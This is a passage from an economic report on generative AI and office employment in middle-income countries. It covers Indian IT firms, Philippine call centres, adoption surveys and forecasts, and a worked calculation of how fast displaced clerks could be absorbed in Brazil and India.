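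Online advertisements also cover a small and unrepresentative part of the labour market. In the World Bank's South Asian data, managers, professionals and technicians account for 89% of advertisements but only 12% of jobs in household surveys. Farm workers account for 0.05% of advertisements and 36% of jobs. This imbalance matters less for a study of office work, but coverage is also uneven among office workers. There are about three professionals for every clerk in the surveys and about ten in the advertisements. The advertisements are therefore least informative about clerks, the office workers AI can most easily replace.

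Some of the main routes into Indian office work barely appear in online job advertisements. Large firms recruit students directly from universities, ministries fill posts through examinations, and small businesses often hire someone the owner knows. If a software company halves the number of students it recruits on campus, its online advertisements may not change. The advertisements provide even less evidence on pay, because only 16% of them state a salary.

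Payroll records avoid most of these problems. Brazil's payroll register, the source for the tariff studies, also records workers' age and occupation, so researchers could use it to repeat the American comparison in a middle-income country. It would still miss a graduate who never gets a formal job and does bookkeeping for cash instead. The Latin American studies that Montes-Rojas and colleagues review cover only exposure to AI. They suggest that generative AI could influence 26 to 38% of the region's jobs and poses a serious risk of automation to 2 to 5%, but they can't show whether firms are hiring fewer people.

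## Outsourcing in India and the Philippines since generative AI

Four years after ChatGPT's release, Indian software firms and Philippine call centres employ more people than before, even though AI should displace workers there sooner than in most of the developing world. These two industries do a large part of the office work that foreign companies send abroad. AI is already good at much of that work, and most of the customers are in rich countries, where firms adopt new software early.

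### How big the two industries are

The main figures come from industry associations, Nasscom in India and IBPAP in the Philippines. Both have an interest in sounding confident, but nobody else counts the whole of either industry as often.

| | India, year to March 2026 | Philippines, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $315 billion | about $40 billion |
| Exports | $246 billion | nearly all revenue |
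| Workers | 5.95 million | 1.9 million |
| Growth in revenue | 6.1% | about 5% |
| Growth in workers | 2.3% | about 4% |
| Revenue per worker | about $53,000 | about $21,000 |

The Indian revenue figures come from Nasscom's *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026), and the headcount comes from Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026*. The Philippine figures come from Manila Bulletin's *Philippine IT-BPM forecast to exceed 3% global average growth* (2026).

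The industry's 5.95 million workers in India hold about 1% of the country's jobs and about 4% of its regular salaried jobs. Their share of formal jobs is higher, because many salaried jobs come without social insurance and so don't count as formal. *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), by the Indian government think tank NITI Aayog, uses a wider count of 7.5 to 8 million technology workers in 2023. It also gives the industry's share of the total workforce as 13%, which is probably an error for 1.3%, since 13% would be about 80 million people.

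The Philippine outsourcing industry holds about 4% of the country's roughly 50 million jobs. If 45% of those jobs are formal, as in Mexico, outsourcing provides about one formal job in twelve. This is more than the World Bank's figure of 3% for finance, information technology and professional services, partly because official statistics usually class call centres as administrative support.

News stories often put the Philippine industry's workforce at 1.3 million instead of 1.9 million, as Context, a Thomson Reuters Foundation news site, did in December 2024. But *Workers Get the Jump on Automation*, an article from before the end of 2022, already attributed the lower number to IBPAP, so it is probably an old count. According to BusinessWorld's *IT-BPM industry still bullish on growth*, the industry has added 450,000 jobs since it drew up a plan in 2022, which implies about 1.45 million workers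 at the start. The count also depends on which firms are included, since contact centres and related back-office firms employ 1.68 million people and the rest of the 1.9 million work in areas such as software and animation.

### Layoffs and hiring at India's largest firms

Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services company, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff, mostly in middle and senior management. Its workforce then fell by 19,755 in three months, to 593,314. The company's head of human resources said it had released only about 6,000 people, because it could not move them to other roles. People Matters reports that a union accused TCS of playing down the cuts.

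TCS hired 18,500 people in the same quarter, according to Storyboard18, so about 38,000 must have left. TCS (2026) reports that it lost 13.6% of its staff to ordinary attrition over the year to June 2026, or about 20,500 people in an average quarter. That attrition and the 6,000 people it released leave nearly 12,000 departures unexplained. Perhaps far more people than usual resigned that quarter, some under pressure, or perhaps the company dismissed more people than it has acknowledged.

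The five largest IT firms, which together employed more than a million people, added only 3,097 between April and September 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). They added 16,055 in the same months of 2026, although an analyst quoted in the article puts that number at 11,000 to 12,000.

| Firm | Staff, September 2025 | Staff, September 2026 | Change in staff, latest quarter | Change in revenue, latest quarter |
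|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 593,314 | 598,056 | +0.7% | +0.5% |
| Infosys | 331,991 | 332,542 | +1.4% | +1.2% |
| HCLTech | 226,640 | 230,339 | +2.9% | +2.3% |

These staff numbers come from Dhruvaraj's *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (2026), EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026) and IANS's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026). The revenue figures are from EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026). Of the other two firms, Tech Mahindra added 1,928 people in the latest quarter and Wipro's headcount fell sharply.

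The three firms in the table together added fewer than 9,000 employees over the year, or 0.8%, and TCS employs 15,000 fewer people than in June 2025. Revenue grew faster than headcount over the year. In the quarter to June 2026, TCS's revenue was 2.7% higher than a year earlier with 3% fewer staff, so revenue per employee rose by about 6%. AI may have helped, but a firm can also raise revenue per employee by dismissing people who are between projects. In the latest quarter, headcount grew slightly faster than revenue at all three firms. Graduates often join in those months, so one quarter is weak evidence that revenue growth has started to create jobs again.

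Young recruits in India have done better lately than research on AI and entry-level work would suggest. In February 2026, Nasscom's president agreed that campus hiring had fallen, Business Standard reported. But HCLTech then hired 6,136 graduates between July and September, up from 1,056 in the previous quarter. TCS expects to hire 25,000 over the financial year and Infosys 20,000. Wipro had hired only 1,000 by October but aims for at least 7,500.

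The losses seem to fall on people in mid-career. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that firms are laying off more workers with five to twelve years' experience than they are replacing. These workers maintain older applications, test software by hand or staff support desks. Sharma said specialised jobs in AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity are growing by about 16% a year, while overall IT hiring has fallen by 3%. A 35-year-old software tester may not have the skills for those jobs, and the graduates who do will cost less to hire.

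### Multinationals' own offices in India

The large firms' filings probably make Indian outsourcing employment look weaker than it is. The whole industry added 135,000 people in the year to March 2026, slightly more than the 133,000 it added the year before. Angel One's *IT-BPM Hiring to Decline Over 26% in H1 FY27* (2026) cites an estimate by the recruitment firm HAN Digital that 95,000 of them joined between April and September 2025. The five largest firms accounted for about 3% of those 95,000.

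Some of the other workers joined global capability centres, offices that multinationals run themselves instead of hiring an outsourcing firm. Nasscom calls these centres one of the industry's growth engines, though its announcement gives no headcount for them. If an American bank ends its contract with TCS and hires the same number of engineers at its own Hyderabad office, TCS shrinks but India loses no jobs.

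HAN Digital projected fewer than 70,000 additions for April to September 2026. The five largest firms added 16,055, which would leave fewer than 54,000 for all other firms, compared with about 92,000 a year earlier. This calculation combines two sources, one of them a forecast made in August, but it suggests that the recovery at the large firms may have hidden a marked slowdown elsewhere.

### Slower growth in the Philippines

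The Philippine outsourcing industry added about 80,000 jobs in 2025. It is projected to employ nearly 1.97 million workers by the end of 2026 (SunStar, *IT-BPM eyes $42B exports, near 2 million jobs in 2026*). *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) gives the growth rates.

| Philippine industry | Revenue growth | Employment growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9.2% | 8.2% |
| 2025 | 5% | 4.4% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 5.3% | 3.6% |

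Employment growth in Philippine outsourcing has halved since 2023, and revenue has grown faster than jobs throughout that period. The gap between the two growth rates was smaller in 2025 than in 2023, though it is forecast to widen. Revenue per worker rose by less than 1% in 2025, which is below American inflation. AI may be making Philippine agents more productive, but very little of this has shown up in what clients pay per worker. In India, revenue per worker rose by almost 4%, partly because some of the growth came from hardware sales, which need few workers.

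In July 2026, the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP) lowered its targets for 2028, citing AI and foreign competition (BusinessWorld, *AI, global competition force Philippines' IT-BPM industry to cut targets*, 2026). Its 2022 plan had aimed for $59 billion in revenue and 2.5 million workers. It now expects $43.3 to $50.5 billion and 1.85 to 2.14 million workers (IBPAP, 2026). At the low end, the industry would lose about 120,000 jobs between 2026 and 2028.

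IBPAP's new targets imply no rise in revenue per worker, although it describes the change as a shift "from capacity to capability", with fewer but more valuable workers. The old plan implied $23,600 per worker, and the new one implies $23,400 to $23,600. IBPAP has cut its revenue and jobs targets by about the same proportion, so it expects to sell less rather than to sell as much with fewer people. JC Punongbayan, an economist at the University of the Philippines, argues in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that the downgrade partly corrects targets that were too ambitious. Reaching 2.5 million jobs would have taken growth of 9.6% a year.

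Official headcounts may also include people who have no work, because Philippine law lets employers put staff on "floating status" for up to six months without dismissing them. Former employees of the American company TTEC allege that it did this to at least 1,500 call-centre workers after the telecoms company Verizon ended a contract. That is less than 0.1% of the industry's workforce, but companies in the Philippines rarely announce layoffs, so there may be many similar cases. Other firms are expanding, including Concentrix, which plans a new site in Quezon City with 4,000 jobs.

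The best evidence on junior workers comes from *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?* (Bjurman Bergman and Wang, 2025), a World Bank study based on interviews with 40 service exporters, 20 workers, and 15 officials and others in the Philippines and Uzbekistan. Firms said AI had displaced few people so far, mainly junior and less-skilled workers. The true number could be higher, because managers have reasons to play down job losses and IBPAP, the Philippine outsourcing industry association, helped collect the data. Most firms were using only a fraction of what their AI tools could do.

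Contact centres provided 89% of jobs in the Philippine outsourcing industry in 2024, according to AMRO. In an International Monetary Fund paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market*, Cucio and Hennig (2025) found that outsourcing has a larger share of its jobs at risk of displacement than any other Philippine sector. The industry is growing despite this very high exposure, and economists and industry leaders disagree about why.

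### Why employment is still growing

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, thinks companies are buying more customer service because AI has made it cheaper. He calls this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had raised coal consumption. A hotel chain that used to answer calls only during the day might now pay for a night shift and add a chat service.

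Lower prices can protect call-centre jobs only if demand grows a great deal. Punongbayan cites a study in which AI helped support agents resolve 15% more problems per hour. A call centre would then need 15% more problems to solve to keep all its agents. If wages make up 60% of its price and it passes on the whole saving, the price falls by about 8%, and that cut has to bring in 15% more work. This may happen where clients had been limiting their service to save money, but a bank's customers don't call more often when the bank pays less per call.

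Slok's evidence doesn't settle whether AI is displacing outsourcing workers either. He points out, as reported in Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers*, that Philippine call-centre employment nearly doubled to 2 million between 2016 and 2025. But that figure covers the whole outsourcing industry, and most of the growth came before companies had much generative AI. Slok also notes that unemployment in the Philippines fell from 9% in 2021 to about 5% in July 2026. But 2021 was a pandemic year, and the unemployment rate doesn't show whether former call-centre agents have moved to other work, such as driving motorcycle taxis.

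Companies may instead be cutting costs by moving more work abroad. In BusinessWorld's *Jobs lost to AI overseas could mean more work for PHL*, IBPAP's head of AI, Dominic Ligot, argues that job cuts in rich countries help outsourcing to the Philippines and India. According to Rogelberg, Filipino call-centre workers earn about $243 to $1,948 a month, compared with an American average of $2,866. AI can make the move easier by translating or by softening an agent's accent. On this account, the Philippines has a growing share of a shrinking number of call-centre jobs, which can continue only until rich countries have few such jobs left to move.

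American politicians could also stop outsourcing sooner. The Keep Call Centers in America Bill is before Congress, and the US telecoms regulator has made its own proposals to bring call center work home. Nearshore Americas reports that an analyst at the research firm BMI expects AI to bring work back too, because software could handle the calls cheaply in the client's own country.

Contracts may be delaying job losses. A client that signed a three-year contract for 500 agents in 2025 may be unable to cut that number until 2028. TCS signed contracts worth $9.6 billion in the latest quarter, more than its revenue in the previous quarter, which means much of its work is agreed in advance. Suppliers that charge by the hour lose income when they automate, while those that charge for each problem solved keep the savings. Ammachchi reports that clients increasingly pay for results, which gives suppliers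 a much stronger reason to replace agents. But Verizon's departure from TTEC suggests that some clients can leave at short notice, so contracts can't explain all of the delay.

AI may also answer the simple calls and leave the harder ones to people. Suppose a call centre handles 600 password resets of four minutes each and 400 billing disputes of ten minutes each. If AI takes half of the resets, the number of calls falls by 30%, but the agents' total time falls by only 19%. A small increase in other work could keep everyone employed. New recruits would still suffer, because they usually learn the job on simple calls.

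If Philippine agents were doing much harder work, clients would probably pay noticeably more per agent, and they don't. This is some evidence that the work hasn't become much harder, unless competition has pushed prices down at the same time. More offshoring and slow AI adoption by suppliers best fit the Philippine figures. In India, large firms have already cut staff, and clients can increasingly write their own software. Mukund Jha told the broadcaster CNA, in a report reposted by Hiru News, that 2 to 3 million outsourcing workers face disruption, but his company sells an AI tool for building apps, which gives him an interest in believing this.

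### Data that could decide between the explanations

All of these explanations predict that employment will keep growing for a while, so industry totals barely help distinguish them. More detailed data would make it possible to tell them apart.

| If employment is growing because | The data should show |
|---|---|
| cheaper service raises demand | customers contacting companies more often as prices fall, counting the contacts that AI handles |
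| clients are offshoring more | call-centre jobs falling in the United States and Australia while they rise in the Philippines |
| contracts delay the cuts | steady staffing on each contract until renewal, then a sharp drop |
| AI takes only simple calls | longer average calls and fewer recruits without experience |

A list of outsourcing contracts with their renewal dates and staff numbers would be especially useful. Economists could compare staff numbers for clients whose contracts ended in 2025 with those for similar clients whose contracts run until 2027, and interest rates would be unlikely to explain any difference. But suppliers keep this information confidential. Social insurance records might be easier to get, and they could show how many people get their first formal job in a call centre each year.

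Trade data can help answer the question about offshoring, and two background papers for the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* deal with trade. Paulo Bastos and Gaurav Nayyar study AI and international trade in services using American evidence. American data are useful here because a shift of work to cheaper countries should raise American imports of the services AI does best, while automation at home should lower them. Hagen Kruse and Shu Yu study how exposed export-linked jobs are to AI, which matters because South Asian suppliers with exposed foreign customers cut their hiring most.

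### The lower rungs of the development ladder

Countries that lose export work could still gain from AI as importers. *AI meets trade* (2026), an OECD modelling study, estimates that AI will raise annual growth in real income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points over the next decade in OECD and G20 economies. Countries that adopt AI slowly can gain from cheaper imports made with it. This is less reassuring for the Philippines, because it exports the service that becomes cheaper.

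Deric Cheng's *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (AI Frontiers, 2025) focuses on countries that have not yet begun to export such services. It describes development as a ladder. South Korea moved from textiles in the 1960s to heavy industry and then electronics, and its income per person rose from $67 in 1953 to $33,000 in 2020. At each step, low wages let it sell abroad, and workers learned skills they took to other firms. A related essay, *AI could keep poor countries poor*, adds that exports earn the foreign currency a country needs to buy machinery.

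Cheng argues that AI removes the early steps of economic development. It can provide digital services for almost nothing, just as countries such as Kenya, which hopes for a million outsourcing jobs in five years, are trying to enter the business. It also makes modern factories more expensive to set up, so newcomers can't compete on low wages alone. Finally, an export industry with few workers trains few people who can later start firms or teach others.

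Cheng's argument is strongest on new entrants. The Philippines has 1.9 million trained workers, established clients and a reputation, while Kenya would have to win clients who can now buy software instead. But the case depends on AI that can completely replace a remote worker, which some experts expect by the end of the 2020s. Employment in India and the Philippines does not show this happening so far. Outsourcing also never offered as broad a path to development as textiles, even in India.

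### What a hiring freeze would cost

TCS and Infosys plan to hire 45,000 graduates this financial year, about 5% of their combined staff. If the whole Indian industry hired at that rate, it would recruit about 290,000 graduates a year. The real number is probably lower, because multinationals' offices and smaller companies often recruit people the large firms have already trained. It is unlikely to be much below 135,000, since the industry grew by that many people last year and they had to come from outside it. Around 200,000 a year seems reasonable.

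This is only about 3% of the recent growth in the number of employed Indian graduates, which is 7 million a year according to Mampatta's figures. But few other employers offer so many graduates a formal job with training. A three-year hiring freeze would shut out about 600,000 people.

Growth in Philippine outsourcing created 80,000 openings in 2025. If 5% of workers leave the industry for good each year, firms need about 95,000 more people to replace them, for a total of 175,000 newcomers. Not all of these are graduates, because call centres also hire people who left college early. In the test D + N > J, a hiring freeze would lower J by 80,000 and raise D by 95,000, even if firms dismissed no one.

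A hiring freeze would also leave the industry short of experienced staff a few years later. Punongbayan proposes paid apprenticeships so that recruits can still learn if AI handles the simple calls. Employers probably won't offer many without help because, as Becker argued, firms gain little from teaching skills that workers can take to another company.

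## How fast displacement would have to be: adoption, forecasts and a worked calculation

Most office workers in middle-income countries work for local banks, hospitals, shops and ministries rather than outsourcing companies. Their jobs are safe for as long as those employers leave whole tasks to people. How long that will last is uncertain, but we can calculate how fast jobs would have to disappear before a country could no longer absorb the displaced workers.

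### Firms that use AI now

For its *World Development Report 2026*, the World Bank surveyed formal firms with at least five workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, and compared them with American firms.

| Share of firms using | United States | Six developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | 34% | 20% |
| AI agents or process automation | 24% | 10% |
| AI agents or process automation, firms with 20 or more workers | 42% | 14% |

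A chatbot can help an employee draft a letter, but an AI agent, software that carries out a task on its own, can take over the task entirely. The last row is therefore the most relevant to displacement, because larger firms have accounts and claims departments where agents could replace several people at once. American firms of that size are three times as likely to use agents.

The 10% probably overstates how much office work agents do, since a firm counts as a user whether it has automated one form or a whole department. Rates also vary widely around the average. Firms in Kenya and Nigeria report using AI about as much as American firms do, so the rates in India and Mexico must be lower than the table suggests. The survey leaves out government offices, which employ many of the clerks.

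Adoption could speed up quickly, because most of the firms already use messaging apps and standard office software. In Nigeria, 21% of firms that keep mainly handwritten records use some form of AI. But American adoption seems to be slowing. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 56.1% of the businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp paid for AI in August 2026, up only 0.4 percentage points from July. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told Nolan that, apart from coding agents, AI companies have yet to build a product that makes most office workers much more productive.

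### Better and cheaper AI

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score with AI on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year, four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) puts the fall at about 47% a quarter since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year.

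The prices businesses pay fall more slowly, partly because businesses switch to better models as they come out. The average price Ramp's customers paid fell by 41% between March and August 2026, from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that AI companies charge for.

As software gets cheaper, low wages protect workers less from being replaced by it. The Manila insurer in the earlier example would not buy software that cost $400 a month, a clerk's whole wage. If the price falls 13-fold in a year, the software costs about $31 a month, and if it falls fivefold, $80. But the insurer also has to connect the software to its records, check the results and pay for mistakes, and those costs fall much more slowly.

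AI is also improving faster than many experts expected. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, counted in hours of expert human work. The record was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying its panel. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

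A model that can complete long tasks can't necessarily do a whole job. *Our latest work*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that in November 2026 the group tried six leading models on its own staff's work and none met the standard it expects of employees. But Epoch's staff do research, and a model that falls short at research may still be able to do a data-entry clerk's job.

Most evidence on employment, including the job advertisements, dates from before AI agents could work for hours unaided, so it is a poor guide to the job losses current systems could cause once firms adopt them.

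### Forecasts for poorer countries

The World Bank's scenarios for 2035 start from the present, when generative AI could do or help with tasks in about a sixth of jobs in low- and middle-income countries.

- In the moderate scenario, 2.5% of the occupations that AI does not yet affect become exposed each year. The exposed share of jobs reaches 25%, or just over 30% if these countries also shift towards the occupations common in rich ones.
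- In the advanced scenario, 10% become exposed each year as AI spreads to routine manual work, including factory and farm work. The exposed share passes 50%.

Both figures include jobs that AI would only assist, so they are much larger than any plausible number of job losses.

The World Bank also projects how many people will use AI. If adoption follows the path of the internet, use in poorer countries rises more than tenfold by 2035. If these countries are on course to catch up with rich ones by 2055, it rises nearly twentyfold by 2035. Both increases start from a very low level. The catch-up scenario assumes a straight line from today's level to 95% of the population in 2055, so about a third of the population would use AI by 2035. A nearly twentyfold rise to that level implies that roughly 2% use it today. That starting level counts only ChatGPT users, so it misses most users in China.

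The World Bank concludes that adoption will matter more than technical progress. This may be true, but the multiples are weak evidence for it, because a share that starts at one sixth can't grow twentyfold. Internet adoption may also be too slow a model for AI, since the World Bank itself finds that AI is reaching poorer countries much faster.

When the World Bank asked firms how AI would change their staff numbers within three years, both American firms and those in the six developing countries expected an average increase of 6 or 7%. Firms in the developing countries also expected AI to raise the output of their existing staff by 11%. Together, these changes would raise their output by about 18%. But the World Bank's most optimistic estimate is that AI will raise potential growth in developing economies from 4.1% to 4.9% a year, which would add only about 2.4% to output over three years.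 One firm can grow by 18% by taking customers from another, but they can't all do it, so the hiring expectations are probably far too high.

### Warnings about office jobs

The best-known warning about office jobs came from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. In May 2025 he said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10 to 20% (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" (Fortune, 2026). By May 2026 he had softened his message, according to Lichtenberg's *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (2026).

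A month later, Amodei wrote that large and lasting job losses may be inherent in a technology that copies human thinking so widely. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), he proposed wage insurance, tax breaks for firms that keep their staff and, if demand for human work falls permanently, a universal basic income funded by taxes on companies or capital gains. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026) summarises the latest, milder version as a warning that AI could replace "some" entry-level office jobs within five years.

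Amodei knows more than outsiders about what AI companies will release next, but he benefits if people believe their products can replace workers. Fortune reports that his company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, has found no material rise in American unemployment so far.

Anthropic's economists have published scenarios for the United States in 2030. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the main results.

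| Scenario | Share of tasks that use AI | GDP compared with no AI | White-collar employment | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | little change | little change |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | about −4% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | nearly a third | +32% | more than −20% | nearly 12% |

In the substantial scenario of Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, 2.5% of American workers have to leave office occupations by 2030. Most of them (1.8% of all workers) have found other jobs by then, often in nursing, electrical work or similar fields. The model does not follow individual workers, and it leaves out the fall in spending when people lose their pay. That omission would matter even more in a middle-income country, where a displaced clerk may find only informal work.

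Other forecasters expect slower change. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject forecasts of double-digit economic growth in the next decade. According to Nolan, Moll argues that such growth would require automation to spread far faster than it ever has. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected big advances in AI by 2030, but expected US labour force participation to fall only slightly, by no more than ageing would cause anyway.

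The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform a professional better than 90% of their peers in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median date for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, was 2047. Together, the experts' answers imply roughly a one-in-five chance by 2039.

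These dates are a poor guide to when AI will replace clerks. An insurer can replace a claims clerk long before AI outdoes the best lawyers. But employers in Manila would not replace clerks with AI that cost five times as much.

### The test with numbers

Take a country with 100 million workers, 50 million of them in formal jobs. Suppose formal jobs would grow by 3% a year without AI, so J is 1.5 million, and that N, the number of new seekers of formal work, is 1 million a year. That leaves 0.5 million formal jobs a year for displaced workers. The World Bank's average for low- and middle-income countries is that AI could automate 4.5% of jobs, which would be 4.5 million in this country. Assume all of them are formal.

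If E is the number of exposed jobs and s is the share of them that AI eliminates, the shortest time in which the country can absorb the losses is

T = sE / (J − N).

If AI eliminates all 4.5 million jobs, T is 4.5 / 0.5, or nine years. If the losses are spread over nine years or more, everyone who would otherwise have had a formal job can still have one. If they take only three years, D is 1.5 million a year and D + N − J is 1 million, the number of people left without formal jobs each year.

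After those three years, 3 million people are waiting for jobs. Once the losses stop, absorbing them at 0.5 million spare jobs a year takes another six years. The country therefore needs nine years in either case, but more people wait when displacement is faster. In practice, many would never return to formal work, since Brazilians who lost formal jobs after the tariff cuts often ended up in informal ones.

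| Change to the example | Years needed to absorb the losses | People left without formal jobs each year if the losses take three years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 9 | 1.0 million |
| AI eliminates only half of the exposed jobs | 4.5 | 0.25 million |
| AI creates one formal job for every three it eliminates | 6 | 0.5 million |
| Every ten jobs lost cost two more, because people spend less | 11 | 1.3 million |
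| Exposed jobs grow by half, as in the World Bank's moderate scenario | 13.5 | 1.75 million |
| Formal jobs grow by 3.6% a year | 5.6 | 0.7 million |
| Formal jobs grow by 2.5% a year | 18 | 1.25 million |
| Formal jobs grow by 2% a year | never | 1.5 million |

The 3.6% row assumes that formal jobs speed up in the same proportion as output in the World Bank's most optimistic estimate.

Formal job growth has the largest effect because the spare jobs are a small difference between two large numbers. If growth falls from 3% to 2%, no spare jobs remain. The 3% is also optimistic, since formal employment grew by 1.8% in Brazil and 0.4% in Mexico in the latest year. Former clerks would also compete for the spare jobs with the country's 50 million informal workers. If informal workers took half of those jobs, absorbing the clerks would take 18 years instead of nine.

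The speed of job losses also affects who is hurt. If clerks work for 35 years on average, about 3% of them retire each year. Employers could eliminate about a quarter of the exposed jobs over nine years by not replacing retirees, but less than a tenth over three years. Even if the same number of jobs disappear, a slower transition means fewer mid-career clerks are laid off and more school-leavers can't get clerical jobs.

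### Putting the forecasts through the test

To apply the American forecasts to the same country, suppose that office and professional work makes up 14% of its employment, as in India, and that a third of those jobs are entry-level. The country then has 14 million office and professional jobs.

| Forecast applied to 14 million office jobs | Jobs lost each year | People left without formal jobs each year |
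|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's substantial scenario: 4% in four years | 0.14 million | none |
| Amodei's 2025 warning: half of entry-level jobs in five years | 0.47 million | none |
| Anthropic's extreme scenario: 20% in four years | 0.7 million | 0.2 million |
| Amodei's 2025 warning: half of entry-level jobs in one year | 2.3 million | 1.8 million |

A country with few office workers and fast formal job growth could narrowly absorb even the loss that Amodei warned of, if it took the full five years. This is partly because the country has so few good jobs to lose. With twice as many office jobs, it would lose 0.93 million of them a year, and more than 0.4 million people a year would be left without formal work.

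Displacement so far has been well below these rates. In the earlier call-centre example, a 20% fall in job advertisements, like the one in South Asia, removed between 2 and 6% of jobs in a year. At that rate, the country would lose 90,000 to 270,000 of its 4.5 million exposed jobs a year, and could absorb the displaced workers. AI would have to eliminate 11% of the exposed jobs every year to use up all the country's spare jobs.

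### Brazil and India

Brazil's household survey shows 102.3 million people in work, about 64 million of them in formal jobs. Formal employment grew by 1.8%, so J is about 1.1 million. The labour force grew by only 0.2%, so N is about 0.2 million, which leaves roughly 0.9 million spare formal jobs a year. In upper-middle-income countries, about 8% of jobs are highly exposed to automation. The same share in Brazil would be 8.2 million jobs.

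India's official survey counts about 616 million workers. Some 3.8% of them, or 23.4 million, are in the occupations that AI could most easily automate. Nearly a quarter, about 148 million, have regular salaried jobs. According to CMIE, salaried jobs have grown by about 3.8% a year over the past three years. That puts J at about 5.6 million at most, because not all salaried jobs are formal. If India's labour force grows by 1% a year, as Mexico's does, N is 6.4 million, though it may well be higher because India's population is younger.

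| Millions | Example country | Brazil | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs exposed to automation | 4.5 | 8.2 | 23.4 |
| New formal jobs a year (J) | 1.5 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| New job seekers a year (N) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 6.4 |
| Spare formal jobs a year before AI | +0.5 | +0.9 | −0.8 |
| People left without formal jobs each year if AI eliminates all exposed jobs in nine years | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| The same, in three years | 1.0 | 1.8 | 8.6 |

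Brazil passes the test if the losses take about nine years. If only 5% of its jobs are at serious risk, the top of the range in studies of Latin America, it needs less than six years. But Brazil passes mainly because its labour force is hardly growing, partly because fewer people take part in the labour market than before the pandemic. If the labour force grew by 1% a year, N would be 1.1 million and almost no spare jobs would remain. Even in the nine-year case, Brazil would have to find about 0.9 million jobs a year for former office workers, nearly as many as it recently added each year in health, education and business services combined.

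India fails the test even without AI, with a yearly shortfall of about 0.8 million jobs. If AI eliminated every exposed job, the shortfall would be four times as large with the losses spread over nine years and ten times as large with them spread over three. AI is unlikely to eliminate every exposed job, but eliminating only a third of them over nine years would still double the shortfall, to about 1.7 million a year.

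### Graduate jobs alone

The numbers are worse for Indian graduates, because they hold most of the exposed jobs. CMIE estimates that about 100 million graduates have work, and that number has been growing by about 7 million a year. This is more than the assumed growth of the whole labour force, which is possible because most people who retire have no degree. About 16.6 million of these working graduates are in the occupations that AI could most easily automate.

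Even if graduates took all 5.6 million new salaried jobs each year, leaving none for drivers, guards or shop assistants without degrees, about 1.4 million more graduates a year would have to do something else, such as farming or working for themselves. That number would rise to 3.2 million a year if AI eliminated all of graduates' exposed jobs over nine years, and to 6.9 million a year if it did so over three.

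Even if every new job went to someone with a degree, salaried jobs would have to grow by 4.7% a year, instead of 3.8%, just to keep up with the supply of graduates. Absorbing the workers in exposed jobs over nine years as well would require growth of about 6% a year.
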